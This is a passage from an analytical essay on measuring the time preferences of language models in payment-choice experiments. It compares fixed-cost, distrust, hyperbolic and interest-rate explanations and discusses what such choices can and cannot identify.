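| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Fourteen of the 16 models have a higher rate at one month than at six months. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may be allowing for "nontrivial switching costs", and mention hyperbolic discounting as the alternative that Mazeika and colleagues proposed.

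At the other end of the table, twelve models, including all six Claude models, have a higher rate at five years than at one year. A fixed cost, one-off distrust or a hyperbola can't explain this, because each makes the rate fall as the delay gets longer. A hazard rate that rises over time could, though some of the increase may be noise, since Claude 4.5 Haiku's reliability at five years was only 0.68.

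### Three accounts of Gemini's choices

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Fish and colleagues tested in late 2025, has both the highest one-month discount rate and the largest fall in rate as the delay lengthens. Multiplying $100 by e^(rate × delay) converts its rates to indifference amounts of $102.09 at one month, $106.40 at six months, $112.75 at one year and $156.83 at five years. The model therefore usually waits for $105 in a month, as it did in 19 of 20 trials. The amounts for GPT-5 are $100.45, $102.63, $104.81 and $127.76.

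A doubt about payment that is the same at every delay can't by itself explain Gemini's amounts. If doubt were the only reason for discounting, the chance of not being paid would have to be 2 per cent at one month and 36 per cent at five years. The discount must also include something that grows with the delay, and the simplest candidate is an ordinary annual rate.

A lump that raises the required sum by a small proportion a adds about a / T to the implied annual rate, which is 12a at one month and 2a at six months. The first two points therefore give two equations:

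24.8% = r + 12a

12.4% = r + 2a

Subtracting one from the other gives a = 1.24 per cent, so r is 9.92 per cent. If the lump is a transaction cost, it comes to $1.25. If it is one-off distrust, it is a 1.23 per cent chance that a delayed payment never arrives. (These conversions treat a as a logarithm, which makes the two equations exact.)

The hyperbola 1 / (1 + kT) has only one parameter, so matching it to the one-month amount determines k, which is 0.251 per year. The table compares each account's predictions at the remaining delays.

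| Delay | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $1.25 cost, or 1.23% one-off distrust, with a 9.92% rate | Hyperbola, k = 0.251 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 24.8% ($102.09) | matched | matched |
| Six months | 12.4% ($106.40) | matched | 23.6% ($112.53) |
| One year | 12.0% ($112.75) | 11.2% ($111.81) | 22.4% ($125.06) |
| Five years | 9.0% ($156.83) | 10.2% ($166.26) | 16.2% ($225.29) |

The fixed cost and the distrust share a column because they give identical predictions. With $100 at stake, adding a $1.25 cost to the immediate sum gives $101.25, and so does dividing the sum by 0.9877 to account for distrust. If the user bears the cost when collecting the money instead of at the outset, refitting the account changes the five-year prediction by only about 20 cents. Telling the two apart would require a different stake, because the cost stays at $1.25 while the effect of distrust grows with the payment.

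The hyperbola fits badly. Its discount rate falls too slowly after the first month, so a chooser who followed it would require $125.06 to wait one year. The highest one-year offer was $120, so that chooser would have refused every one-year offer.

The lump has an advantage in this comparison because it has two parameters and the hyperbola has one, but adding a second parameter does not give the hyperbola a plausible fit to Gemini's rates. Azfar's version, which adds a constant time preference, can match the first two points only if that preference is about minus 62 per cent a year, which means a strong wish to be paid later. The gamma family of beliefs about the hazard rate can match those points more plausibly, but it then predicts 8.3 per cent at one year and 2.8 per cent at five years, both well below Gemini's rates.

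The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a fixed cost of 63 cents and a rate of 5.1 per cent. Those figures predict rates of 5.8 per cent at one year and 5.3 per cent at five years, compared with the 5.7 and 6.0 per cent that Fish and colleagues found. A hyperbola fitted to the one-month rate predicts 12.4 per cent at six months, nearly twice the observed 6.4. Mazeika and colleagues had reported a close hyperbolic fit for GPT-4o, but their offers covered a much wider range and were too coarse to reveal a fixed cost of this size. GPT-5's nearly flat rates allow for a fixed cost of only two cents.

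This does not establish that Gemini allows for a cost or distrusts the payer. The fit is based on four noisy points from one model, and two of them were used to set the parameters. Moving the one-month switching point by one ten-cent step would change the estimated cost by 12 cents. Gemini's five-year rate of 9.0 per cent is also below the fitted 9.92. Neither a cost nor one-off distrust can explain this, because both can only add to the underlying rate.

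Fish and colleagues describe a search over rates from 0 to 20 per cent but report 24.8 per cent for Gemini at one month, so they must have searched more widely for the separate delays. They also give two different delays for the experiment that varied the user's name, one month in the design and one year in the results. Gemini's rates in that experiment were 12 to 13 per cent. If the delay was one year, as seems likelier, they are close to the 12.0 per cent in the table. If it was one month, they are only half the main estimate of 24.8 per cent, and the steep early fall in Gemini's rates may not be real.

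### What models charge for a user's time

Gemini's written reasons for taking the $100 include the mental load of tracking a future payment. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how models value a user's inconvenience. The researchers told six models, all now well out of date, to act as an assistant to a user who had just arrived for an appointment, had nothing else to do that day, and could get part of the price back by agreeing to wait. They varied the refund from 10 cents to €1,000 and found the sum at which each model agreed to wait half the time.

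| Model | Price of a 60-minute wait | Same offer, with the user asking in the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |

The highest price is about 55 times the lowest, and small changes to the question changed some prices greatly. Mixtral's price was €31.98 for a doctor's appointment and €2.10 for a lawyer's. Llama's price rose from €0.96 to over €1,000 when the researchers asked in Chinese. If models are this inconsistent about an hour in a waiting room, a transaction cost estimated from one wording of a money question may not apply to another wording.

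Waiting an hour for an appointment takes an hour of the user's time, whereas waiting a month for a payment takes perhaps a few minutes of it. At GPT-4o's price for an hour of the user's time, its fixed cost of 63 cents is equivalent to about seven minutes, ignoring the difference between dollars and euros. That is a believable amount of time for dealing with a payment. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only other model in both studies, had an hourly price twice as high and a fixed cost, calculated in the same way, of only 11 cents. Two models are too few to show a pattern, but in these two a higher price for the user's time did not go with a larger fixed cost.

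Cedro and colleagues also found behavior closer to distrust. Most of the models sometimes refused money that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that an offer to pay for no wait looked suspicious. A model can invent a reason after the fact, but impatience and effort don't easily explain the refusals, since the user would neither wait nor do anything. However, an offer of free money is unusually suspicious, and a model that refuses one may still trust an ordinary promise of $105 in a month.

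## Interest rates, inflation and whose money is at stake

A model may have a good reason to choose $100 today over $100.20 in a month even if it treats the later payment as certain and ignores any inconvenience to the user. If a savings account pays 5 per cent a year, the user can deposit the $100 today and have $100.42 in a month. Economists have long worried that answers about money reflect such interest rates more than patience.

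### The arbitrage argument

Money is useful for what it buys, so a time preference strictly concerns when people consume things. The date of a payment matters only if it changes when they consume, and it usually has little effect on that. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the standard economic model, in which people spread their spending over their lives. An unexpected $100 at age 20 raises spending by about $5 a year, or about a penny a day. Even a student who can't borrow but expects a much higher income in two years would spend only about 15 cents more a day over those two years.

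Suppose there is also a bank that lends and takes deposits at the same rate, say 5 per cent, and that the delayed payment is certain and costs nothing to collect. An impatient person offered $100 now or $106 in a year can choose the $106, borrow $100 today, and repay $105.13 when the payment arrives. They still have $100 to spend today, and they have 87 cents left after repaying the loan. A very patient person choosing between $100 now and $105 in a year should take the $100, because it will grow to $105.13 in the bank.

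Both people switch at $105.13 if they know about the bank and prefer more money to less. An experimenter would infer an annual rate of 5 per cent for each of them, however much they differ in patience. Economists call this the arbitrage argument, after the practice of profiting from a difference between two prices for the same thing. In the choice rule, v(S) includes whatever the chooser could do with the smaller sum in the meantime. With a bank that pays rate i, the rule becomes X > S × e^(iT), which no longer contains the pure time preference d(T).

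Banks charge more for loans than they pay on deposits. Suppose someone can save at 4 per cent and borrow at 18. However patient they are, they should refuse to give up $100 today for less than $104.08 in a year, and should accept anything above $119.72. Maribeth Coller and Melonie Williams proposed in 1999 that answers between these limits reveal the person's own discount rate, while answers at the limits, which statisticians call censored, show only that the rate lies somewhere beyond them.

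Cubitt and Read (2005), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, compared this "censored data view" with two others. On the straightforward view, choices about money reveal preferences about consumption directly, and on the separation view they reveal only market rates. Cubitt and Read found none of the three fully satisfactory. They objected to the censored data view because someone who takes money early can spread it over several dates, so even an answer between the limits can mislead.

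An example shows how large this error can be. Someone has no time preference, cannot borrow, earns no interest on savings, and values each day's spending at the square root of the amount. The payment they choose is the only money they have to spend over two days. If they had to spend it on the day it arrived, they would prefer $20 on the second day to $15 on the first, since the square roots are 4.47 and 3.87. But if they can save, they can take the $15 on the first day and spend $7.50 on each day, for a total value of 5.48 (2.74 per day). They would need $30 on the second day to match that. An experimenter who saw them ask for twice as much money to wait one day would call them extremely impatient.

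The example exaggerates the error because it leaves the person nothing else to live on. If the person also had money for ordinary spending, a few dollars more or less on one day would barely change the value of the next dollar, and most of the error would disappear. In a reply titled *Can Intertemporal Choice Experiments Elicit Time Preferences for Consumption? Yes*, Harrison and Swarthout (2011) tested the troublesome combinations of preferences directly and found them empirically implausible.

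### What people do instead

People don't follow the arbitrage argument. If they did, those with similar access to banks would give similar answers, close to market rates. Among the studies that Cohen and colleagues review, a representative sample of Danes had an average discount rate of 28 per cent a year, and low- and middle-income Americans required about 16 per cent a month. Coller and Williams told some of their subjects how the offers compared with market interest rates, but the answers still varied too widely to fit between plausible borrowing and saving rates.

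The stakes in experiments are small, so people may not bother to compare the offers with bank interest rates. But the stakes were large for American military personnel who left the service in the 1990s and had to choose between a lump sum of roughly $25,000 to $50,000 and a series of annual payments. The annual payments were worth more to anyone with a discount rate below 17 to 20 per cent. More than 65,000 people made the choice, and 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel and half of the officers took the lump sum. Some may have wanted to avoid the reserve role that came with the annual payments. A later study of the military retirement system, where this complication did not arise, found much lower discount rates.

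People also don't necessarily spend each payment on the day they receive it, although nearly 90 per cent of the discounting papers that Cohen and colleagues surveyed assumed that they do. In one experiment, participants could take a cheque immediately or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque then waited over two weeks to cash it. They can't have needed the money urgently, yet they gave up a return that no bank would have matched. Doubt about the later cheque could explain this better than impatience.

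People's finances affect their answers. Erin Krupka and Melvin Stephens studied 1,194 Americans who answered questions about earlier and later money between 1972 and 1974, when inflation was climbing. The return they required to wait rose by 35 percentage points over the period, and it fell for households whose finances improved. Inflation rose by only about eight points, so it can't account for the whole increase. In another study, low-income people showed different amounts of present bias before and after payday when choosing between payments. They showed no such difference when choosing when to work, though a change in patience should have affected both choices.

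Human choices about money therefore fall somewhere between the two extremes. Interest rates and cash shortages influence these choices but don't determine them, and the mix of influences differs from person to person.

### Five per cent as financial advice

The evidence that people ignore banks is a weaker reason to dismiss the arbitrage argument when a language model is choosing. Models are trained on a great deal of financial advice, and the newer ones calculate interest almost perfectly when Fish and colleagues give them a rate. A model that advises someone to compare an offer with a savings account is giving textbook advice.

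The table compares an illustrative account paying 5 per cent, continuously compounded, with the indifference amounts of two models from 2025.

| Delay | $100 in a 5% account | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $100.42 | $100.45 | $102.09 |
| Six months | $102.53 | $102.63 | $106.40 |
| One year | $105.13 | $104.81 | $112.75 |
| Five years | $128.40 | $127.76 | $156.83 |

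GPT-5's choices match the financial explanation at every delay, to within the gap between neighbouring offers on the list. A pure time preference or a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent would produce the same figures. But the financial explanation has an advantage here because it gives a reason for the rate to be 5 per cent, whereas a preference or a hazard rate could just as easily have been 1 or 30 per cent.

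If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $105 in a year buys what $101.90 buys today. Someone who spends money as soon as it arrives, and who doesn't mind waiting, would need $103.05 in a year to be as well off as with $100 now. Someone who would save the $100 doesn't need to adjust for inflation separately, because it reduces the buying power of the promised payment and the $105.13 in the bank by the same proportion. The 5 per cent interest rate already includes 3 points to make up for inflation and 2 points of real gain.

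A model that listed "lost interest" and "inflation" as separate reasons and added them would count inflation twice. It would require $108.33 in a year, an implied annual rate of 8 per cent, even without any impatience or distrust. Mistakes like this, or different assumptions about where the user would put the money, could explain some of the differences between models.

Most of the models had a higher rate at five years than at one year. The choice of investment might also explain this rise, whereas fixed costs and one-off distrust cannot. Banks often pay more on longer deposits, and financial advisers commonly recommend shares only for money that clients won't need for five years or more. A model that compared a one-year offer with a savings account and a five-year offer with the stock market would show the same rise. Nobody has tested whether the models make these comparisons.

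Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rates, especially the 24.8 per cent at one month, are harder to explain as returns on savings. They might instead reflect a guess about the user's debts. Someone with credit-card debt at 20 per cent would do better to pay off $100 of it now than to wait a year for anything less than $122.14. The highest one-year offer was $120, so a good adviser would tell this person to take the $100 every time. In the trial where Gemini chose $100 over $105 in a month, it ended its explanation by noting that it knew nothing about the user's "specific financial cushion". Credit-card debt would not explain why Gemini's rate falls by half at six months, but a worry about the user running out of cash in the next few weeks might.

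### Adviser, player or recipient

If the model's answer depends on the user's bank balance, the measured preference may not be the model's own. The main studies also put the model in different positions.

| Study | Position of the model | What the answer could express |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Chooses for an unnamed user | Financial advice, or a guess about the user |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Picks the state of the world it would prefer | The model's own ranking, or that of a character |
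| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Answers a questionnaire written for people | An imitation of a typical respondent |

An adviser's high discount rate may be caution on someone else's behalf. Gemini 3 Pro Preview applied a slightly higher rate for users with typically female names, which matches a large international survey in which women were less patient than men. This is one sign that the model estimates what its user would want, since it is hard to see why a preference of its own would depend on the user's name. The difference is too small to explain much of Gemini's rate, however.

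Some of the outcomes in the wider study by Mazeika and colleagues make the model the recipient, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model has no use for a parrot and no bank account to receive $1,000. To answer, it must imagine being a person who has both, imagine what it could do with money itself, or treat the question as an exercise. The first approach would give the discount rate of an imagined person. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that models answer different types of hypothetical question consistently, but it doesn't show what they would do with real money.

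An early experiment suggests that it matters whether a model is advising or acting. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had GPT-4 choose between gambles while playing a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, and then had it advise people of those ages. When it played a teenager or a senior citizen, it became less loss-averse, meaning that it weighted losses less heavily relative to equal gains. As an adviser, it recommended that senior citizens be less loss-averse than the other two groups. GPT-4 is now far out of date, and the gambles involved no delays, so these results can't show how a role affects discounting in current models.

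The closest evidence on delayed money comes from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who found that a small Qwen model became less patient when they had it answer as a heroin-dependent patient. The sums and delays were the same in both conditions, so the role must have caused the change. This shows that a model can adjust its answers to fit an assigned person, but not whose preferences it expresses when no person is assigned.

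### Money that nobody pays

Payments in these studies are hypothetical. In research on human subjects, Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that choices differ systematically between real and hypothetical money. Many of the comparisons had only 6 to 40 people, but one with 449 rural Ugandan households also found no significant difference.

This reassurance doesn't extend to language models. People answering a hypothetical question can draw on years of earning and spending, and their answers resemble the choices they make for real money. A model has no such history of its own. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models would act as they say they would. They also could not rule out that the models were repeating answers to similar games from their training text.

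Ross and colleagues told their models to choose between "two monetary options", such as $920 now or $1,000 in a month. Nothing in the question suggests that anyone will pay. A model may recognise it as a standard test, as one did in the chat described earlier, and give whatever answer it associates with the test. It may calculate interest if it treats the question as a test of rational behaviour, or imitate an impatient person if it treats it as a study of human psychology.

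An experimenter could pay a real user according to the model's choice. The model's advice would then have real consequences for someone, as it would in the work that businesses may soon give these models, but the model itself would still have no reason to be impatient.

### Rewards other than money

Experimenters who study people can prevent saving and borrowing from affecting choices by offering something that has to be consumed at a particular time. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, participants chose an unhealthy snack 51 per cent of the time when they would eat it a week later, and 83 per cent of the time when they would eat it at once. They couldn't borrow against the later snack. Another experiment offered thirsty people squirts of juice within a single hour, and banks don't pay interest for a wait of five minutes. About 40 per cent chose the earlier squirt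 when it was available immediately, compared with 20 per cent when both squirts were 20 minutes further away.

In one study, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger estimated a beta of 0.97 for money and 0.90 for work. One would expect this difference if access to savings and credit hides some of people's present bias when the reward is money.

Using consumption goods as rewards creates other problems. A second chocolate bar is usually less enjoyable than the first, so even someone who isn't impatient may require several later bars to give up one now. An experimenter who treats two bars as twice as valuable as one will overestimate the discount rate. Participants can also offset the chocolate they receive by skipping their usual afternoon snack.

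Language models don't eat or drink, but an agent working on a long task uses compute, meaning processor time. It could choose between 10 minutes of compute now and 15 minutes in an hour. The agent can use this reward in the task, so it doesn't have to imagine a bank account. But companies rent compute by the hour, so the arbitrage argument applies again if the agent can buy or sell it. If it can't, the best choice depends on the deadline and on whether early results would help with later steps, so taking the 10 minutes could be good planning. If the delay is so long that the compute goes to a separate conversation, the agent is choosing whether to help another run of the model.

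Offering finished work for a user, such as one report today or two tomorrow, avoids the problem of interest, since a report can't earn any. But the model is still acting as an adviser, so its answer depends on when the user needs the first report and whether the second has any value.

Outcomes for other people go further towards removing the problem of the missing bank account, since the model doesn't have to be the recipient. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare numbers of lives saved and years of healthy life, without delays. They found that value rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, so each doubling adds the same amount:

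U(N) = a × ln N + b

If these questions included a delay, the discount rate would depend on b. Suppose a model is indifferent between saving 100 lives now and 110 in ten years. If value were proportional to the number of lives, the implied annual rate would be 0.95 per cent. With the logarithmic formula and a = 1, it is 0.20 per cent if b is 0 and 0.07 per cent if b is 10. Choices without delays can't determine b, because adding the same constant to every outcome's value leaves those choices unchanged. The model may also doubt that a rescue promised for ten years' time will happen, just as it may doubt a promise of money.

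## What choices alone can and cannot identify

More choices without delays would never determine b, because every value of b predicts the same choices when there are no delays. Econometricians call a quantity identified if ideal, unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. They call two explanations observationally equivalent if both predict the same choices in every case under study. Several explanations of discounting are observationally equivalent when the only data are choices between dated sums, so more trials and finer lists of offers would reduce the noise without showing which explanation is right.

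### Three equivalences

The proofs below assume that the chooser multiplies the value of each payment by its chance of arriving and gets nothing from a payment that doesn't arrive.

A constant hazard rate λ adds to an exponential pure time preference ρ, because e^(−ρT) × e^(−λT) = e^(−(ρ + λ)T). A chooser with a time preference of 2 per cent and an expected hazard of 8 per cent therefore ranks every pair of dated payments the same way as a chooser with those rates swapped. Delaying both payments doesn't separate the two rates, because the same formula applies to each payment. If the discount function d(T) and the probability of payment p(T) have other shapes, choices still reveal only their product, d(T) × p(T). Multiplying d by some function of the delay and dividing p by the same function leaves every choice unchanged, provided that p remains a possible probability.

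One-off distrust and present bias are just as hard to separate. A present-biased chooser values a delayed payment at βδ^T × v(x). A chooser who thinks any delayed payment fails with probability f values it at (1 − f)δ^T × v(x). Both give immediate money its full value, so if β = 1 − f, they make the same choices at every delay and every stake. Adding a front-end delay to both options cancels either factor, so it can show that all delayed money loses a fixed fraction of its value, but not whether present bias or distrust is the cause.

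Extra weight on certainty can add a third factor of the same kind. A measured factor of 0.9 is then the product of three numbers, and each could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.

The remaining equivalence concerns rewards that grow. Tannira and Bettencourt write the value of waiting as the size of the reward, R(T), times a discount function, G(T), and point out that slower growth of the reward looks the same as faster discounting. Multiplying R by e^(−aT) and G by e^(aT) doesn't change their product, so it doesn't change any choice. For example, if a reward grows by one unit a day and the chooser discounts at 5 per cent a day, its value is T × e^(−0.05T), which peaks on day 20. Someone who expects the same reward to lose 2 per cent a day to rot, and discounts at 3 per cent, also collects on day 20. The same ambiguity can arise with money, because the experimenter sets the number of dollars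 but not how much the chooser expects them to buy.

The hidden terms can also have opposite signs. Tannira and Bettencourt consider a loss that a person dreads while waiting for it. At short delays, the measured discount rate is the true rate minus the rate at which dread accumulates. Looking forward to a gain lowers the measured rate in the same way, so a low measured rate could result from strong impatience offset by pleasure in waiting.

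### Probability times utility

These equivalences are examples of an older problem in decision theory. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's choices among bets reveal both their probabilities and the value they put on outcomes. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference assumes that $100 is worth as much to them in the rain as in dry weather.

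The game theorist Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in a letter published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In his example, a man's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but would enjoy each dollar half as much without her. A dollar paid if she lives is worth 0.5 to him, and a dollar paid if she dies is worth 0.25, so he bets as though her chance of survival were two in three. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he bets as though she were certain to live. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) works through this example in detail.

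His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions in both cases, so the observer cannot tell from them that anything is wrong. Other reactions do show up in his choices. Suppose he would become more cautious about money if she died, and would then value x dollars at √x. He would prefer $100 on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she lives to $100 on her death (an expected utility of 10 against 5). With $9 at stake, he would prefer the bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). His apparent beliefs change with the stake, which shows that the value of money to him depends on the outcome.

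The economist Edi Karni has often used a short piece of algebra to show how little the choices determine. Let π(s) be the probability of state s, and u(s, x) the value of x dollars in that state. Pick any positive number a(s) for each state, and let A be the sum of π(s)a(s) over all states. Then define

σ(s) = π(s)a(s) / A and w(s, x) = u(s, x) / a(s)

The new probabilities σ add up to one, and σ(s) × w(s, x) equals π(s) × u(s, x) / A. Dividing every value by the same A doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the new probabilities and utilities predict the same choices as the old ones. Choices therefore identify the product of probability and utility in each state, but not the probability and utility separately.

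A promise of money can have the same structure. Suppose an employer offers a worker $100 now or a larger sum in a month, which will arrive only if the firm survives. If it does, the worker will still have a salary and need the money less. A worker who thinks the firm has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, and values a dollar in that event at 95 cents, requires $106.33 to wait. A worker who puts the chance at 95 per cent and values the dollar at 99 cents requires the same amount.

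Karni and David Schmeidler proposed adding to the data a person's preferences among lotteries with stated odds over combinations of a state and a prize, such as a 30 per cent chance that the wife lives and the husband receives $50. If these preferences agree with the person's ordinary choices within each state, and both obey the axioms of expected utility, together they determine a unique probability for the states that matter to the person's choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises this result. Nobody can offer the husband such a lottery, because no one controls the odds of the operation. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way.

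### Discount factors in models of repeated choice

Economists who study schooling or retirement use dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person picks one of a few options each period and each choice affects what happens later. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out how much such choices reveal. They assumed that part of an option's value depends on circumstances the researcher can observe, and that the rest varies randomly and independently from period to period. They also assumed that people know the true probabilities of what will follow each choice.

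Even then, choices do not identify the discount factor. For any discount factor, any distribution of the random part, and any values for one reference option, exactly one set of values for the other options reproduces the observed choices. This holds even for a discount factor of zero, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person who plans ahead from one who ignores the future and happens to like the options whose rewards come later.

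Take a training course that brings a benefit worth 10 units in the next period. People's choices show that, all things considered, taking the course is worth 2 units more to them than skipping it. If u is how much they enjoy or dislike the course itself, and δ is the discount factor, then

u + 10δ = 2

This fits people who dislike the course (u = −7) and care about the future (δ = 0.9), people who mildly dislike the course (u = −3) and care less about the future (δ = 0.5), and people who enjoy the course (u = 2) and don't care about the future at all.

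An exclusion restriction can identify the discount factor. It assumes that some circumstance affects the future without affecting how people value the options now. Suppose a subsidy doubles the later benefit but leaves the course itself unchanged, and the overall advantage rises to 7 units. Then u + 20δ = 7, and subtracting the first equation gives δ = 0.5. In richer models, several discount factors may satisfy the restriction. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) shows that exclusion restrictions generally narrow the discount factor to a finite set of values, and that without them no choice data could contradict these models.

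Experiments with dated sums contain a restriction of this kind because the experimenter raises the later sum while keeping the immediate one the same. This makes it possible to measure a composite discount function. But Magnac and Thesmar assumed correct beliefs, and nobody knows what a language model believes about an unnamed payer. If the people in the example thought the benefit had only an 80 per cent chance of arriving, the measured 0.5 would be 0.8 multiplied by a true discount factor of 0.625.

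### When the chooser may be irrational

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. A reward function represents those goals by giving a score to each action in each situation. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis of this problem to hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounters.

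The problem is much worse if the agent may also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. They proved that even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce the same behaviour.

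Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such a planner, however contrived it seems. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program for it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. A few extra lines of code can turn a description of the behaviour into an agent that wants nothing and acts by rote, or into one that wants exactly what it does. These explanations are therefore about as simple as possible, while a realistic account of a person's aims and biases is longer. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a notion nobody has defined precisely.

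If a model takes $100 now over $105 in a month, the theorem allows at least three explanations. The model's goal may be to get its user money soon, and it chooses well. Its goal may be to get the user as much money as possible, and it chooses badly. Its goal may even be to keep money from the user for as long as possible, and it chooses badly. Few economists would take the last explanation seriously, because they assume that a chooser usually picks the option it values more. That assumption is sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it has to come from outside the data.

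A more ordinary version of this problem affects present bias. A person who chooses as if beta were 0.9 may really value immediate money more, or may want to save and keep failing to. Their choices on the day are the same either way, so those choices can't show whether a helper should respect a preference or correct a failure.

### What the data do fix

Enough choices with the same payer, wording and stake identify the composite discount function for that combination. They give the indifference amount at each delay and can be used to predict how the chooser would respond to other offers of the same kind.

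The composite discount rate also limits how large each cause can be. If every cause makes waiting less attractive, no single cause can be larger than the whole. This would not hold if a model took pleasure in anticipation, a possibility Tannira and Bettencourt discuss, or valued the second $100 more than the first. Where it does hold, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's doubts about being paid have upper limits: a 2 per cent chance of nonpayment at one month and 36 per cent at five years, which would explain all the discounting Fish and colleagues found. A constant rate of pure time preference could not exceed the composite rate at any delay, so Gemini's can be no higher than 9.0 per cent a year, its composite rate at five years. For GPT-5 the limit is 4.7 per cent. These limits are only as accurate as the measured rates.

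The shape of the composite can rule out some causes. Uncertainty about a constant hazard rate, for example, can never make the implied rate rise with delay. Let h(T) be the average hazard rate among promises that have survived to time T. Differentiating the average gives

h′(T) = −Var(λ)

where Var(λ) is the variance of the hazard rate among the surviving promises. A variance can't be negative, so h never rises. The implied annual rate is the average of h from zero to T, so it never rises either. This covers every belief about a constant hazard, including the one that Sozou used to derive the hyperbola.

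The table lists what several choice patterns would rule out if they were distinguishable from noise. It assumes that value is proportional to money unless otherwise noted.

| Pattern in the choices | Causes that can't explain it alone | Causes that could |
|---|---|---|
| The implied rate rises with delay | Fixed cost, one-off distrust, beta, unknown constant hazard | A hazard that grows over time, better returns on long investments |
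| The percentage required for waiting falls as the stake grows | Hazard, one-off distrust, beta | Fixed cost, a pressing need for a little cash, value not proportional to money |
| The one-month rate stays far above the one-year rate when both payments are delayed | Fixed cost, one-off distrust, beta | Heavier discounting over short intervals, rounding habits |
| The sum required falls as the delay grows | Any hazard, any impatience | Error, a wish to be paid later |

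A cause that can't fully explain a model's choices may still contribute to them. For example, a model that slightly distrusts every payer could still have an implied rate that rises between one year and five if it also expects better returns over five years.

### Whether there is a stable utility to find

All of this assumes that a fixed set of values underlies a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested that assumption on twelve models available in June 2026 in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The models chose between investments with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single letter. None of the questions involved a delay.

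The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on several requirements of consistent choice. The table shows the scores on four of these requirements for half of the models.

| Model | Prefers an option that is better in every way | Ranks three options consistently | Treats identical options alike | Ignores an inferior third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
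| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

A score of zero for identical options means the model picked the same letter almost every time. The last column measures how much the odds between two options change when the researchers add a third that is worse than both. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds change by a factor of about 15.

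Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that the instability shows only when two options are close in value. A discount rate is calculated from an indifference amount, at which the model values two options equally, so it depends most on the model's least stable choices.

Swapping the order of the options gives some protection. Suppose the model's true preference for the later payment is v and its bias towards the first option is α. With half the questions in each order, it chooses the later payment with a frequency of

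½ × [σ(v + α) + σ(v − α)]

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. This equals one half only when v is zero, so a constant bias doesn't move the indifference amount. It does flatten the curve around it, which makes the amount harder to locate.

A third option changes the indifference amount if it favours one of the other two, but not if it only strengthens or weakens the preference between them. Buchanan and Foster's score doesn't distinguish these cases, so the effect of a third option is harder to judge. An experimenter who shows a model a whole list of offers might therefore find a different discount rate from one who shows each pair separately.

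For the seven open-weight models, the researchers read the model's internal score for each answer letter instead of sampling answers. This removes sampling noise but doesn't separate the causes of discounting. In a question about delayed money, the gap between the two scores would combine the effects of impatience, doubt and any other causes, just as the choices do.

These results justify describing a composite discount function as an approximate regularity under a fixed wording, but not as an exact quantity inside the model. The evidence also comes from risky investments and one-letter answers, so a model that writes out its reasons before choosing between dates may be more or less consistent.

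### Whether the separation matters

Anyone who only wants to predict a model's choices might object that the composite of impatience and doubt is enough if both produce the same behaviour. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) supports this objection by showing that an econometric model with unidentified parts can still yield a definite prediction of what people would do under changed conditions.

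Whether it does depends on the change. Consider two choosers who both require $105.13 in a year instead of $100 now. One trusts every promise and has a pure time preference of 5 per cent a year. The other has no time preference but expects promises to fail at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The table shows how much each would require after various changes to the offer.

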